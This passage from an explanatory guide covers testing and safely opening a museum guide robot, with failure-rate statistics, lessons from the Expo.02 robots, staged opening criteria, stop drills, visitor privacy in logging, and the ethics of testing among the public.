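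(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. For 30 or more trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

At 2,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

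The same arithmetic shows how easily tests miss a rare failure. If something goes wrong once in 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 trials is

1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 26%

About three times out of four, the team would finish its tests without seeing a failure that later occurs about twice a day. The team would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

#### When the same people test repeatedly

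These figures assume independent trials, but the museum might ask 30 people to make ten requests each. Most of one person's requests may then fail or succeed together, depending on how well the speech recogniser recognises their accent. Ten requests from one person therefore provide less information than one request from each of ten people.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation. It is 0 if a person's results are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person's results are all the same. The number of independent trials that would give as much information is roughly

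effective trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2, the museum's 300 requests are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent requests. The table shows how much the number of testers matters when all 300 requests succeed.

| Testers | Requests each | Effective trials | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day at 2,000 requests |
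|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | 1.4% | 28 |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 6.6% | 131 |

The team has to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because a run without failures cannot show how failures cluster. Results from the same day can also be correlated. If all 300 testers come on one quiet Tuesday, the result applies only to quiet Tuesdays, and adding more testers that day would not change this.

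#### After a failure

If one of 300 independent trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Repairing the fault creates a new version of the system, so the team can't just drop the failed trial and keep the rest. If the team changes the software after trial 250 and the last 50 trials succeed, those 50 successes give an upper bound of about 6% for the new version. The earlier trials count only if the team has good reason to believe that the change could not have affected them.

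The museum cannot show through trials alone that serious injuries are rare enough. At 2,000 requests a day on 300 days a year, a limit of one serious injury a year is one in 600,000 requests. The museum would need about 1.8 million trials without a serious injury to show that the rate is within that limit. It therefore has to rely on low speed, weak motors and protective stops, and test each one directly.

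### Eleven robots at a Swiss exhibition

The robots at Expo.02, Switzerland's national exhibition of 2002, show what can happen when a system opens before it is ready. Up to 11 wheeled robots guided visitors around a robotics exhibition for 159 days. *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, by Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, reports 13,313 hours of operation and 686,405 visitors. The robots' hardware and software are long out of date, but few later projects have published such detailed counts.

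They counted 4,378 failures, meaning problems that needed human intervention. Of these, 4,086 stopped a robot from working until somebody helped. Most came from the Windows computer that ran the speech and facial expressions, and only 176 came from hardware. The count leaves out robots that stopped too close to an obstacle. Staff often had to push these robots away, so they had more work than the total shows.

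Development had run late, and the software was still in its test phase when the exhibition opened. In the first three weeks, a robot ran for an average of 1.41 hours between failures. From the fourth week to the end, the average rose to 4.61 hours, but with ten robots running, that still meant about 25 interventions a day.

*Robox at Expo.02* (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003) gives a higher figure for the same robots: 8.6 hours between failures once the first four weeks are excluded, up from less than one hour at first. The two papers share several authors but can't be based on the same count of failures. Both figures from Tomatis and colleagues fit their total of 4,086 failures. For 8.6 hours to fit that total as well, the fourth week would have to be far worse than the first three, but Tomatis and colleagues report that the robots had already become more reliable by then. Their lower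 figure is therefore safer to use.

Some failures took a month or more to appear. In the fifth week, heat in the hall made laser scanners fail. The software kept receiving the last scan, so the robot drove into the next object in its path. The engineers had not foreseen this and added a check afterwards. A laboratory test with a frozen sensor reading would have revealed the fault before opening.

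People also caused failures that no software test would have found. The robots lost their position 504 times, mostly because somebody had pushed them without first disconnecting the motors. Siegwart and colleagues say that staff did this most often, to clear a jam of robots and visitors, and that visitors then copied them. Visitors also pressed the emergency button very often to see what it did.

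### Criteria for opening

The team should set its criteria for opening in advance, as it did for the laboratory tests. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Severity | Examples | Needed before opening | Response after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | A blow that could injure; a stop control that fails; a threat to a visitor; wrong directions to a fire exit | None in any trial, and every protective limit has passed its own test | Switch off the robot or the function at once |
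| Moderate | The wrong gallery; an invented ticket price | 95% upper bound below 2% | Switch off the function if a batch of 200 requests contains nine or more |
| Minor | A misheard word that the robot asks about; a long pause | Fewer than 10% of requests | Review once a week |

With 300 independent trials, the robot can have one moderate failure and still pass, but not two. If 30 people make ten requests each and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the robot can't pass even with no failures, because the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.8%. The museum needs more testers, or it has to accept a higher limit and state that it did.

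Meeting these criteria should lead to a limited opening, for example:

1. For the first three weeks, the robot gives directions on weekday mornings, to about 200 people a day. Its arms stay switched off, and two attendants stand beside it.
2. It then works all day on weekdays and leads visitors to exhibits.
3. It works on Saturdays, with both attendants there at the busiest hours.
4. The museum switches on the arm gestures. Only after another period without serious failures does it reduce the staff to one attendant within sight.

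Each step changes one or two things, so the cause of a new failure is easier to find. Each step also needs its own count of successes, because three good weeks of quiet mornings provide little evidence about how the system will perform on a busy Saturday.

As in the invited trial, the team counts any help from the attendants as a failure when deciding whether to continue. Otherwise the museum may conclude that it no longer needs the attendants.

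#### Practising the stop

A stop control protects visitors only if somebody uses it in time. In the Haidilao restaurant, three employees struggled with a dancing robot for about a minute. The museum should therefore hold unannounced drills for every employee who may be on duty, in the open hall with its usual noise.

If five employees all stop the robot successfully, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same arithmetic as before. Thirty successes without a failure lower that limit to about 10%. The museum can reach thirty by repeating the drill at the start of shifts, which also helps employees remember it.

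A drill should continue after the robot stops, because someone has to keep visitors away from it, save the log and decide whether to restart. The team should also have a child press the stop button, since visitors at Expo.02 pressed it constantly. If the robot can't restart safely after an unnecessary stop, staff will be tempted to cover the button.

### Keeping records without recording everyone

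The team should calculate the failure rate per request rather than per hour of operation, because an hourly rate can make a robot that mostly waits look reliable. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their guide robot TritonBot operated for 108.7 hours in February 2018 but spent only 22.1 of them talking to people or guiding them.

For each request, the museum could log the time, the software version, the noise level, the recogniser's text, the reply and any help from staff. It doesn't need to keep recordings of everyone. The robot can hold the last 30 seconds of sound and video in memory and overwrite them unless somebody presses the stop button or an attendant marks a failure.

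This protects bystanders, but it misses failures that nobody notices, such as a misheard question that gets a plausible answer. To find these, the museum can record everything for a few announced hours each week and have someone compare the recordings with the log. Even the text can contain names or details of a disability, so the museum should limit who can read it and delete it after a set time.

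People who walk past are the hardest problem in a trial on site. The Nottingham researchers applied for ethical approval in April 2024 and got it in July, after six revisions and a formal assessment of the risks to people's data. Much of the delay was over how to treat bystanders. The researchers put up posters and labelled each camera whenever it was recording, and gallery staff told people at the entrance about the recording, including those who couldn't read a poster. The researchers decided to use recordings of children only for especially relevant episodes, with a parent's consent and the child unrecognisable. The robot itself collected no data about visitors.

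Asking everyone to sign a consent form works badly in a crowd. When a robot served water in a university canteen and a concert hall lobby, some people ticked "no" for every question, including whether they understood that taking part was voluntary. Groups could also contain several people who had signed and one who had refused.

*On Experimental Robot Deployments in Public Spaces* points out that posters may keep some people away and attract others who come only for the robots, which can distort a study. A museum has less reason to worry about this because it isn't trying to measure spontaneous behaviour. Visitors also have a right to know that a machine is recording them.

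The team should also check each morning that the log is working. Liang and colleagues say that researchers quite often lose a session because somebody forgot to start a recording or a battery ran out.

### Reviewing incidents and withdrawing the robot

After a serious incident, the attendant should save the log before restarting anything, because a restart can erase the evidence. The team then works out what happened, which earlier test should have revealed it and whether the same cause could produce other failures. Every review should end with a new test, a change to the operating conditions or a written reason for doing neither. The team should review near misses too, because it can learn as much when a child jumps clear of the robot's arm as when the arm hits a child.

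*Expect the Unexpected* argues that handling unforeseen failures takes social and organisational arrangements as well as technical ones. For the museum, the non-technical arrangements could be as simple as having an engineer who answers the phone on Saturdays and a second employee who can take over the information desk.

The museum should also decide in advance when it will withdraw the robot. It might do so if:

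- the robot injures someone, or comes close to it;
- the stop control fails in use or in a drill;
- no trained attendant is available;
- the supplier has changed the software and the team has not repeated its tests;
- noise, light or crowds go beyond the operating conditions and the planned fallback does not work.

For moderate failures, the limit of nine in 200 allows for chance. If the true rate is 2%, a batch of 200 contains four failures on average, and about one batch in 50 contains nine or more. If the rate has risen to 5%, about two batches in three will reach the limit. The limit therefore rarely causes a needless withdrawal, but the team may need two or three batches to notice a real change.

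The attendant on duty must be able to switch the robot off without asking a manager, because a manager who has invited the press has a reason to keep it running. Restarting it should require the agreement of somebody who has read the incident report. The museum should also keep its printed maps and information desk, because the robot is much easier to withdraw if visitors can manage without it.

### Should the public find the rare failures?

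A serious argument for opening early is that trials can miss faults that appear in daily use. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests will probably not appear in 300 trials, and few museums can run 3,000. Some of the faults at Expo.02 appeared only after one or two months of daily use. Bu and colleagues (2024) argue that if researchers don't test robots thoroughly in public first, cities may write their rules only after companies have put large numbers of robots on the streets, which could expose the public to more risk.

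But the people in the hall have not agreed to take part in a test. MassRobotics, a Boston robotics organisation that hosted a workshop on the subject in September 2025, says that existing rules mostly treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects. These categories don't account for machines that operate among people who never consented to them. A sign at the entrance informs visitors but gives them little choice, because they still have to cross the hall. A route that avoids the robot, or hours when it is switched off, would let them opt out.

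A staged opening removes much of the conflict, because finding a rare failure takes a certain number of requests, which the robot can reach without a full opening. At 200 requests a day, it reaches 3,000 in 15 days, about two weeks longer than the day and a half it would need at 2,000 a day. At either rate, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests will affect about three people on average, but in the staged opening an attendant is standing next to them. If the team then takes two days to repair the fault, it will affect about four more people in a full opening and probably nobody else in a staged one.

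This reasoning holds only for failures that do little harm. It is reasonable to risk sending a few visitors to the wrong gallery if they have been warned and staff are there to apologise, but not to risk injuring a child with the robot's arm. Before opening, the team has to ensure that the arm either cannot hit a child or cannot hurt one, however rarely they expect it to happen.

The difficult cases are failures whose severity nobody foresaw, such as those of the scanners at Expo.02. The robots there had a top speed of 0.6 metres per second and foam bumpers with contact sensors, and a separate processor stopped them if they exceeded the speed limit. Siegwart and colleagues say they never saw a robot cause a dangerous situation, even though the robots together broke down several times a day and one drove blindly into an object. Low speed and soft bumpers reduce harm even when the cause of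 a collision is unknown. The case for opening early is much weaker for a robot that can't be limited in this way, such as a humanoid that falls over when it loses power.
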